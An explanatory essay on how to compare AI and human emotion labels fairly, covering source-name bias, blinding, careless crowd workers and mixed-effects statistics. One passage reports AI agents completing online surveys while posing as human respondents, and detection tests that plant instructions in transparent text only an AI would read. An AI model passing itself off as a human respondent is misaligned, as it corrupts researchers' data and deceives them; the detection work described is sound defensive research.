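(The published test statistics suggest that the two studies used different standard deviations, so it is safer to compare figures within a column.)

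Some of these penalties are reasonable, since a collector may pay more for a painting because a person made it. But a picture's brightness doesn't depend on who made it, and people still rated pictures as less bright under the AI name. When Horton and colleagues gave separate groups either AI names or no names, the penalties for skill and expense remained, but many of the others were no longer significant. Seeing both names in one session seems to extend the bias to qualities that have little to do with the maker.

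The accuracy of an emotion label shouldn't depend on who produced it. The nearest evidence on whether the source affects accuracy ratings comes from *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025), in which a representative sample of 3,861 British adults read a news article about universal basic income. Adding a line that said ChatGPT had generated the article lowered its accuracy rating by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, but didn't change support for the policy. Half the sample had first read a short explanation of generative AI, and the published estimates imply that the line lowered their ratings by about 0.08 points, compared with 0.24 for the other half. The survey took place in mid-2024, when many people had heard little about generative AI, so the effect may be smaller now.

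In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people one of two short stories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found no reliable effect of the author's name on ratings. The average rating was 4.72 out of 7 under a human name and 4.52 under the AI's, a d of about 0.14. That is close to Bellaiche and colleagues' figure for liking, and too small for an experiment of this size to detect. But participants' estimates of the writing time were 148 minutes for the supposed human author and 6 for the AI. Source bias might therefore affect answers about how carefully someone had chosen an emotion label far more than answers about the label's accuracy.

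The penalty may also grow when people think for longer. In *Where does the bias begin?* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), 126 students rated AI-made paintings with randomly assigned source names. Half saw each painting for half a second while remembering a four-digit number, and they rated paintings 0.11 points lower on a seven-point scale when the name was an AI's. The others looked for at least five seconds and reflected before rating, and their penalty was 0.45 points. However, the researchers had told this group to consider the painting's "intended creative meaning", which probably made them think about the maker. The Michigan evaluators had time to reflect, but nobody asked them to consider what the annotator had intended.

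### Empathy under three disclosure conditions

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, used real human and AI texts, so they could compare the effect of the name with the effect of the writing. Their 100 pieces of advice for a friend facing a break-up came half from people and half from GPT-4. The researchers picked the ones that earlier readers had found most human. In the first experiment, they told participants that people had written the advice, that an AI had generated it, or nothing about the source. These are the average ratings for overall quality, from 1 to 5:

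| Source given | Human advice | GPT-4's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.64 | 4.13 |
| None | 3.60 | 4.08 |
| AI | 3.52 | 3.91 |

GPT-4's advice scored higher in every row. The source name had no significant effect on overall quality or on any of three kinds of empathy, at the study's strict threshold of p < 0.01.

This result is less reassuring than it looks. The researchers excluded 288 of the 931 participants because they couldn't recall what they had been told. The final groups had 268 people for the AI name, 218 for the human name and 155 for no name. If the groups started out equal, the no-name group lost about half its members and the AI group about one in seven. The final groups may therefore have differed in other ways besides what they had been told.

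In the second experiment, Festor and colleagues dropped the group that saw no named source and showed the source on every page with an icon. Among the 500 people left after exclusions, naming AI as the source now lowered ratings of overall quality from 3.91 to 3.60 and of emotional empathy from 3.41 to 3.08. It had no significant effect on whether the author seemed to recognise the friend's feelings or want to help. Who actually wrote the advice still mattered more than the named source. GPT-4's advice averaged 4.05 for quality, and the human advice averaged 3.46.

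Readers scored emotional empathy by judging whether the author seemed to experience similar emotions or situations. A reader who believes that an AI has no emotions has a good reason to give it a lower score, even for identical words, so the lower score isn't necessarily a bias.

### Knowing that some of the work is AI-made

Each participant in Festor and colleagues' study saw at most one source name. Evaluators in a blind comparison see work from both sources, and if they know this, they may start trying to identify the AI's work.

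*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Presenting a profile as AI-written lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. Horton and colleagues told one group that AI had made some of the images, without saying which. This group rated the images as less skilful than a group told nothing about AI.

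General suspicion like this should lower the ratings of both labels more than it changes the choice between them. It may also have been weaker in the Michigan study. *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models* reports that the researchers told evaluators they wanted to understand how people interpret emotional expressions in text. That description doesn't mention AI, though some evaluators may have suspected AI was involved.

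### Do people like what they think is human?

When people guess the source, they tend to think a person made the work they like. In late 2024, a blog asked its readers whether a human or an AI had made each of 50 pictures, 26 of which were AI-made. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed the answers of 9,152 people who also named a favourite. They judged their favourite to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while other people judged the same pictures to be human-made 54.6% of the time.

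A picture was 22.1 percentage points more likely to be someone's "human" pick if it was also their favourite, after adjusting for how readily each person calls pictures human and how human each picture looks to people in general. The gap was almost identical for AI-made favourites (21.8 points) and human-made ones (22.4), so it can't come from people correctly recognising human art.

These respondents named a favourite after judging all the pictures, so they may have picked it from the ones they already believed were human. Chen and colleagues' second study used data from an earlier poetry experiment with the opposite order, in which 230 people rated each of ten poems before saying whether a person or an AI had written it. Each extra point on the seven-point quality scale was associated with a rise of 11.5 percentage points in the chance of a "human" answer. The participants also rated the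 AI poems higher (5.30 against 4.18), so judging by quality misled them.

The reversed order shows that the link doesn't depend on people reporting their guess first, but not that liking a poem caused the guess. The consent page said the study was about perceptions of authorship, so people may have been guessing as they read and rated each poem accordingly. Some other impression, such as a sense that the poet meant something, could also have raised both answers, or people may have wanted their answers to be consistent.

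There is better evidence that beliefs about the source can affect ratings. Other participants in the poetry experiment learned that either a named poet or an AI had written the poems, and those given a poet's name rated them 0.81 points higher than those told an AI had written them. People who received no information rated poems they believed were human-written 0.89 points higher than poems they believed were AI-written. The two gaps are similar but may not have the same cause, and the names of famous poets may have raised ratings by themselves.

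To test whether enjoying a work makes people more likely to think a human made it, researchers would have to change how much people enjoy the work without changing the work itself or directly influencing beliefs about its source. Chen and colleagues suggest reminding people of an incidental reason for their enjoyment. If people treat enjoyment as evidence of a human maker, the reminder should weaken the link between enjoying a work and judging it human-made.

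So evaluators of emotion labels may say they preferred the "human" label only because they assume a person wrote the one they liked.

### Clues in the labels

A few emotion words reveal less about their source than a poem does, but each Michigan evaluator saw 50 pairs. Over a session, an evaluator might have noticed that one source tended to give more labels, choose more specific ones or list them in a different order. The evaluators received no feedback, so they could have noticed two styles without knowing which was the AI's.

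Length may have helped workers guess the source of Zhu and colleagues' texts. The AI summaries averaged 44 words and the human ones 36, and summaries were the only task where workers guessed the source noticeably better than chance. The AI also did best on summaries when the texts were shown without names. In the other two tasks, the AI texts were slightly shorter than the human ones. Three tasks are too few to tell whether length was responsible.

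The number of labels can also affect people's choices even if they don't guess the source, because a longer answer may look more thorough. This can't explain GPT-4's 60.7% share on ISEAR, where both sources gave exactly one label. SemEval allows several labels, and GPT-4's share there was slightly lower. Extra labels may have helped GPT-4 on GoEmotions, but the researchers don't report how many labels each source gave.

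Assertive wording has a clearer effect. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), language models were instructed to write answers that sounded either authoritative or uncertain. Crowd workers, who couldn't see these instructions, marked the errors, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. The workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive answers. They also marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers. Newer models don't make these findings obsolete, because the mistakes were the readers'.

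A label such as "anger" has no tone, so this problem mainly concerns free descriptions. "The writer is clearly furious" may seem more accurate than "The writer may be somewhat annoyed", even to an evaluator who isn't sure how angry the writer is.

The position of an option also affects how often people choose it. Every painting specialist in Zhao and colleagues' experiment chose the painting marked A more than half the time. Even when the order is random, this habit pulls the measured preference share towards 50%. If one in ten evaluators always picked the first label, and the others preferred one source 63.3% of the time, the measured share for the whole group would be 62%.

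### Controls and blinding checks

Randomizing the order within each pair is therefore the minimum. Showing each order to half of the evaluators is better, but it requires an even number of evaluators per text.

Both sources' labels should also have the same format, including punctuation and capitalization. Listing the emotions alphabetically removes another clue to the source, but loses a little information if one source had listed the strongest emotion first.

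Matching the number of labels is harder, because deleting "disappointment" from "anger, disappointment" would change the answer being judged. Researchers can instead report the model's preference share separately for pairs where it gave more labels, the same number or fewer. Suppose these shares are 70%, 60% and 50%. A preference for more labels can't explain the 60%, because both answers in those pairs have the same number. The 70% may partly reflect better answers, since an extra label can be correct.

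Asking evaluators where they think the labels came from can show whether they suspected an AI. This should come after all the judgements, because asking earlier would encourage people to guess the source of the labels for the remaining texts. Researchers could start with an open question that doesn't mention AI, then ask evaluators to guess the source of each label in a few pairs.

These results can mislead, though, if evaluators' guesses follow their preferences. Suppose evaluators can't tell the sources apart, 62% prefer GPT-4's label, and three-quarters of all evaluators say that a person wrote the label they prefer. Then 56% will attribute GPT-4's label to a person, and only 44% of guesses will be correct. The same tendency could lower the score of evaluators who have some ability to spot the AI to 50%, which would make the blinding look perfect.

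It helps to have a separate group guess the source without rating anything. Wang, Cao and colleagues did this before their experiments, showing students pairs of paintings, one by AI and one by a human, and paying them according to how accurately they picked the AI's. They kept only AI paintings that students hadn't identified significantly more often than chance. About 60 students judged each painting, so one that 60% of them identified could still pass. The check therefore shows only that the paintings were hard to recognise.

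The Michigan texts would also allow a direct test of source bias. People and GPT-4 gave identical labels to 467 of them, so researchers could truthfully tell half of a new group of evaluators that a person had chosen the label and the other half that an AI had, then compare the accuracy ratings. Any difference beyond chance would be an effect of the stated source. The bias might be larger on texts where the right label is less obvious.

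## Recruiting evaluators and analysing their answers

Some crowd workers don't read the texts, and instead click through the task as quickly as they can or let an AI answer for them. Hiding the source of each label doesn't prevent this.

### Workers who use AI to answer

Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025), in *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, looked for AI writing in the free-text answers to seven online surveys. Four of the surveys took place in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so every answer flagged there was presumably a false alarm. The researchers asked four language models whether each answer was AI-written:

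| Detector | Flagged, 2021 surveys | Flagged, 2023–24 surveys | Corrected for false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.2% | 30.6% | 26% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.9% | 38.6% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 41.2% | 55.9% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 42.3% | 53.7% | 20% |

The last column, which is not in the study, is (later share − earlier share) / (1 − earlier share). This gives the true share of AI-written answers if a detector catches all AI text and its false-alarm rate stays the same. The corrected figures are closer together than the raw ones, but either assumption could be wrong. In the largest of the later surveys, GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 49% of answers and GPT-4 flagged 32%, a smaller share than GPT-4 had flagged in any survey from 2021.

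Studies from 2026 found that the rate of suspected AI use depends heavily on the platform. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk in summer 2025 and recorded what people copied and pasted. They suspected AI use if someone copied survey text and pasted in outside text, pasted at least once per open question, or admitted using AI. At least one of these criteria applied to 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk.

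Looser criteria for AI use give higher numbers. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. But Xu and Malkin saw at least one copy or paste in 31% of responses and didn't count that alone as evidence of AI use.

AI agents that complete a whole survey by themselves are a separate problem. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tested for them on seven platforms. Their tests checked typing rhythm and included instructions in transparent text that only an AI would read. At least one of the five best tests was failed by 6% of respondents on Prolific, 19.6% on Qualtrics's panel and 41% on Mechanical Turk. The rate among 211 people who took the survey in person was 2.4%, which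 was not significantly different from Prolific's. Mechanical Turk closed permanently on 30 September (Amazon Mechanical Turk, 2026).

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) gives even lower figures, with agents making up 1% or less of respondents from every provider except Mechanical Turk. Prolific funded that study, and a critic quoted in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) objects that outsiders can't test the company's detector. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues' results make the low figure for Prolific more credible.

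Most of the evidence on people who use AI to answer studies concerns typed answers, but confidence questions, accuracy ratings and forced choices need only clicks. In Xu and Malkin's study, suspected AI users did worse than other participants on a multiple-choice comprehension question (67% correct against 91%), although current chatbots answer it correctly. The researchers think some people used AI for the typed answers and clicked through the rest without paying much attention. Inattention is therefore probably a bigger threat than AI use in a study that needs only clicks.

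AI agents that got into a survey could bias a comparison of human and AI labels, because they may choose one source's labels more often. Respondents who failed Zhang, Walatka and colleagues' tests rated using AI to complete surveys as much more ethical than other respondents did. Suppose agents picked a model's label 90% of the time, and all evaluators together picked it 62% of the time. If 5% of evaluators were agents, real people would have picked the model's label 60.5% of the time. If 41% were agents, that figure would fall to 43%. The Michigan study probably wasn't affected, because it first appeared in December 2024, before such agents were widely available.

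### Careless answers

Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* gives examples of careless answers. In a survey of 11,114 American adults in November 2024, 7% said yes to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions, and 10% claimed to have visited the International Space Station. On average, the share of respondents choosing an answer was about 7 percentage points higher when it came first in the list. The sample came from general online panels, so workers on a research platform may be more careful.

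The confidence question is probably the easiest to answer carelessly, because people often say yes out of habit, a yes makes the evaluator look competent, and nobody can prove it wrong. If 7% of the Michigan evaluators always said yes, the others said it 72% of the time, which hardly differs from the overall rate of 74%. But people who say yes without reading would also stay in any analysis limited to confident answers, such as the Michigan figures on agreement.

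A forced choice is easy to fake because either click looks reasonable. Random clicks pull the preference share towards 50% and lower agreement between evaluators. Ratings are harder to fake because the two numbers have to be consistent with each other and with the choice. An evaluator who gives "annoyance" a 6 and "anger, disappointment" a 2, then chooses "anger, disappointment", was probably not paying attention.

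Completion speed is a poor check for AI-written or bogus answers. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), 28 of the 44 researchers who reported seeing AI-written answers named unusually fast completion as a sign. But Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users took a median of 607 seconds, against 372 for others, though the difference was not significant. Pew Research Center also warns that looking for fast or identical answers misses most bogus respondents.

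These checks are more promising for emotion labels:

- **Planted pairs.** For "Thank you, you made my day", the labels could be "gratitude" and "disgust". Someone clicking at random would get five such pairs right 3% of the time. Allowing one mistake raises that to 19%, so a lenient rule needs more pairs.
- **Unreadable texts.** An evaluator who is confident about the emotion in a scrambled sentence is probably confident about everything.
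- **Repeated pairs with the labels swapped.** Someone who always clicks on the left will contradict themselves every time.
- **A typed question.** Typing rhythm was the most effective of Zhang, Walatka and colleagues' tests for AI agents, and it can't work if evaluators only click.

Researchers should decide whom to exclude before they see which labels each person preferred. Otherwise they may be stricter with evaluators whose answers they don't like.

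Careful evaluators can also become careless. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* reports that agreement among three students labelling tweets fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. In later batches the students gave longer runs of identical labels, which the researchers call autopilot labelling. They also sped up, but mostly before agreement fell sharply, and they agreed no less often on the tweets they labelled quickly.

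The time between the students' labels for the same tweet predicted agreement much better. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled the tweet within a minute and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. The researchers suggest that people working at the same time share a frame of mind. The near-perfect agreement could also mean that the students were talking to each other.

Inattentive evaluators are easier to spot in forced choices than in labelling. If the two labels appear in random positions, a careful evaluator has no reason to keep clicking on the same side, whereas a run of "negative" labels may just mean that several negative tweets came in a row. In 50 choices, about one careful evaluator in six would click on the same side at least eight times in a row by chance, but only about one in a hundred would have a run of at least twelve.

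### Answers made up on the spot

An evaluator can read every word and still have no opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, take two ideas about this from behavioural science. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to put something down. A constructed preference is an opinion that someone forms on the spot from whatever stands out, so it may change with the wording or the occasion. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training an AI on people's judgements of its replies.)

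The researchers looked for unstable answers in two existing collections of ratings. In one, there were 683 cases where the same person had rated nearly identical exchanges with a chatbot, and in 20% of these cases the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

In the other collection, people rated how harmful requests to an AI were. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, a person's ratings of the two differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. However, those 281 cases came from only three pairs of requests.

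Dropping the least consistent people changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the requests. The less consistent half had rated requests 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. (The abstract gives 13 points as the effect of dropping inconsistent people, but if the halves were equal in size, dropping one would move the overall average by only about 6.6.)

It isn't clear that the new verdicts are better. Someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the link between consistency and high harm ratings may partly reflect the limit of the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering people this way improves the AI systems trained on their ratings.

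Choosing between "annoyance" and "anger, disappointment" for the cancelled show may well produce non-attitudes, because many people have never thought about which is better. Showing evaluators some pairs twice gives a rough estimate of how common non-attitudes are. For example, if evaluators make the same choice on 80% of repeated pairs, then 40% of the choices were guesses, assuming that people with firm opinions always repeat their choice and people who guess do so half the time. The true figure would probably be higher, since Spiller found that people tend to repeat their guesses.

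Repeating a question can't reveal that evaluators interpret it differently, because each can still answer consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which may mean "informative" to one person and "emotionally supportive" to another. Likewise, one evaluator may think an accurate label names the strongest emotion, and another that it names every emotion present.

### Whose perception the sample represents

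Whole groups of people can differ in how they interpret labels. The Michigan researchers accepted only adults in the United States who were native speakers of American English, so the 62% reflects how those readers see the labels. The human labels came from other people, including raters in India for GoEmotions and writers from many countries for ISEAR.

American evaluators may have given low ratings to some human labels that Indian readers would find accurate, so part of GPT-4's lead could come from its labels being closer to an American reading of English.

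Recruiting more Americans would make the 62% estimate more precise, but it wouldn't help show whether nationality explains GPT-4's lead. Showing the same pairs to native English speakers in India would. If GPT-4's share were about the same there, nationality would be an unlikely explanation. A company sorting messages from American customers needs to know how Americans read them, but a claim that GPT-4 labels emotion better in general should be tested with evaluators from several countries.

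Comparisons between groups in a crowd sample can also mislead, because people may lie about who they are. Pew Research Center's trap questions, such as the one about the space station, flagged people who claimed to be Hispanic 22 percentage points more often than people who claimed to be non-Hispanic White. Pew thinks insincere respondents often claim to be Hispanic or young when they aren't. If ethnic groups appear to judge labels differently, the difference could therefore come partly from people who misreported their ethnicity.

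### The standard error of 62%

A standard error measures how much a result would typically vary if researchers repeated the study with new evaluators and texts. If all 2,948 choices in the Michigan study were independent, the standard error of GPT-4's share would be

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 2,948) = 0.0089

or 0.9 percentage points. But each of the 59 evaluators made about 50 of them, and someone who likes detailed labels will tend to favour them all session.

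The within-evaluator correlation, ρ, describes how alike one person's choices are. It is 0 if people don't differ in how often they favour each source, and 1 if each person always favours the same one. When each evaluator makes m choices, the squared standard error grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 50 choices per evaluator and an assumed ρ of 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98. The standard error is 0.9 × √1.98, or about 1.3 points. The 2,948 choices give about as much information as 1,490 independent ones.

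The Michigan researchers don't report ρ, but 53 of their 59 evaluators favoured GPT-4's label, which offers a rough check. The expected number is about 56 if ρ is 0, 51 or 52 if it is 0.02, and about 48 if it is 0.05. So 0.02 looks reasonable, although a sample of this size can't rule out somewhat higher or lower values.

Choices are also clustered by text. If GPT-4's label for a comment is clearly wrong, all three people who judge it will tend to reject it. The kappa of roughly 0.15 estimated earlier from the agreement figures can serve as the correlation between choices about the same text. With three choices per text, this correlation adds (3 − 1) × 0.15 = 0.30 to the design effect, bringing it to 2.28. The standard error becomes about 1.35 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 59.4% to 64.6%.

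GPT-4's lead is far too large for this correction to matter. If its share had been only 52%, though, it would have differed significantly from 50% with the simple standard error but not with the corrected one.

### Models for choices and ratings

A mixed-effects model handles both kinds of clustering together and estimates their size from the data. It combines fixed effects, which are the same for everyone, with random effects, which vary between evaluators or texts. For forced choices, the suitable version is mixed-effects logistic regression:

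1. Record each choice as 1 if the evaluator picked the model's label and 0 if they picked the human one.
2. Express the probability of a 1, p, as log odds. A probability of 50% has log odds of 0, and 62% has log odds of 0.49.
3. Give each evaluator i a personal leaning, uᵢ, and each text j its own leaning, vⱼ, so that log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + uᵢ + vⱼ. The baseline β₀ is the overall lead. The model assumes that each set of leanings follows a bell curve around zero and estimates how wide the curve is.
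4. Add anything else that might matter, such as the dataset, which label came first or whether the model gave more labels.
5. Average over evaluators and texts to get back to a percentage. Skipping this step overstates the lead, because β₀ describes a typical evaluator and a typical text. With the correlations assumed above, an overall share of 62% corresponds to between 63% and 64% for the typical case.

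Ratings need an ordinal mixed model, which uses their order without assuming equal steps. It treats each rating as a hidden opinion on a continuous line, with six cut-points, c₁ to c₆, dividing the line into the seven ratings. For each cut-point k,

log odds of a rating above k = β × source + uᵢ + vⱼ − cₖ

where source is 1 for the model's label and 0 for the human one. Here uᵢ measures how generous an evaluator is, and β measures how much better the model's labels do.

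The formula assumes that β is the same at every cut-point, which is roughly true of the reconstructed Michigan ratings. The odds of getting at least a 3 were 2.0 times as high for GPT-4's label as for the human label. For ratings of at least 4, 5, 6 and 7, the ratio was between 1.8 and 1.9. Only the lowest cut-point, a rating of at least 2, stands out, with a ratio of 2.3, because GPT-4's labels very rarely got a 1.

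An evaluator who prefers GPT-4's style will rate its labels higher all session. The generosity term uᵢ can't account for this preference because it raises both sources' ratings equally, so the model should also let β vary between evaluators and between texts. Otherwise the standard error of GPT-4's lead will probably be too small.

### More texts or more evaluators per text

With money for 3,000 choices, a team could ask one person about each of 3,000 texts, 30 people about each of 100 texts, or anything in between. These are the standard errors for 60 evaluators who make 50 choices each, with the same share and correlations as before:

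| Texts | Evaluators per text | Standard error of the overall share | Standard error for one text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 1.2 points | 49 points |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1.3 points | 28 points |
| 300 | 10 | 1.6 points | 15 points |
| 100 | 30 | 2.2 points | 9 points |

(The last column is for a text on which 62% of all possible evaluators would choose the model's label.)

For a claim about the source, adding more texts is better than adding more evaluators per text. But with only one evaluator per text, researchers cannot measure agreement or distinguish a disputed text from an unusual evaluator. Using three evaluators per text reduces precision very little and makes both possible, at least on average.

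The total number of evaluators matters more. If 12 people made 250 choices each on the 1,000 texts, the standard error would rise from 1.3 to 2.2 points. If 120 people made 25 each, it would fall to 1.2. The shorter sessions would also leave evaluators less time to start answering without thinking.

Three votes provide very little evidence of evaluators' preference on a single text. If evaluators had no preference at all, all three would agree by chance on a quarter of the texts, or about 250 of the 990 Michigan texts. Six unanimous votes are needed to reach the usual 5% significance level. If the true split on a text were 62 to 38, a team would need about 130 votes to have an 80% chance of detecting the preference.

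A mixed-effects model allows for the small number of votes per text by pulling each text's estimated share of votes for GPT-4's label towards the overall share. In a simplified calculation with a correlation of 0.15 between votes on the same text, if all three evaluators chose GPT-4's label, the estimated true share is 75%, not 100%. If all three chose the human label, the estimate is 41%, not 0%, so a larger group might still be almost evenly split.
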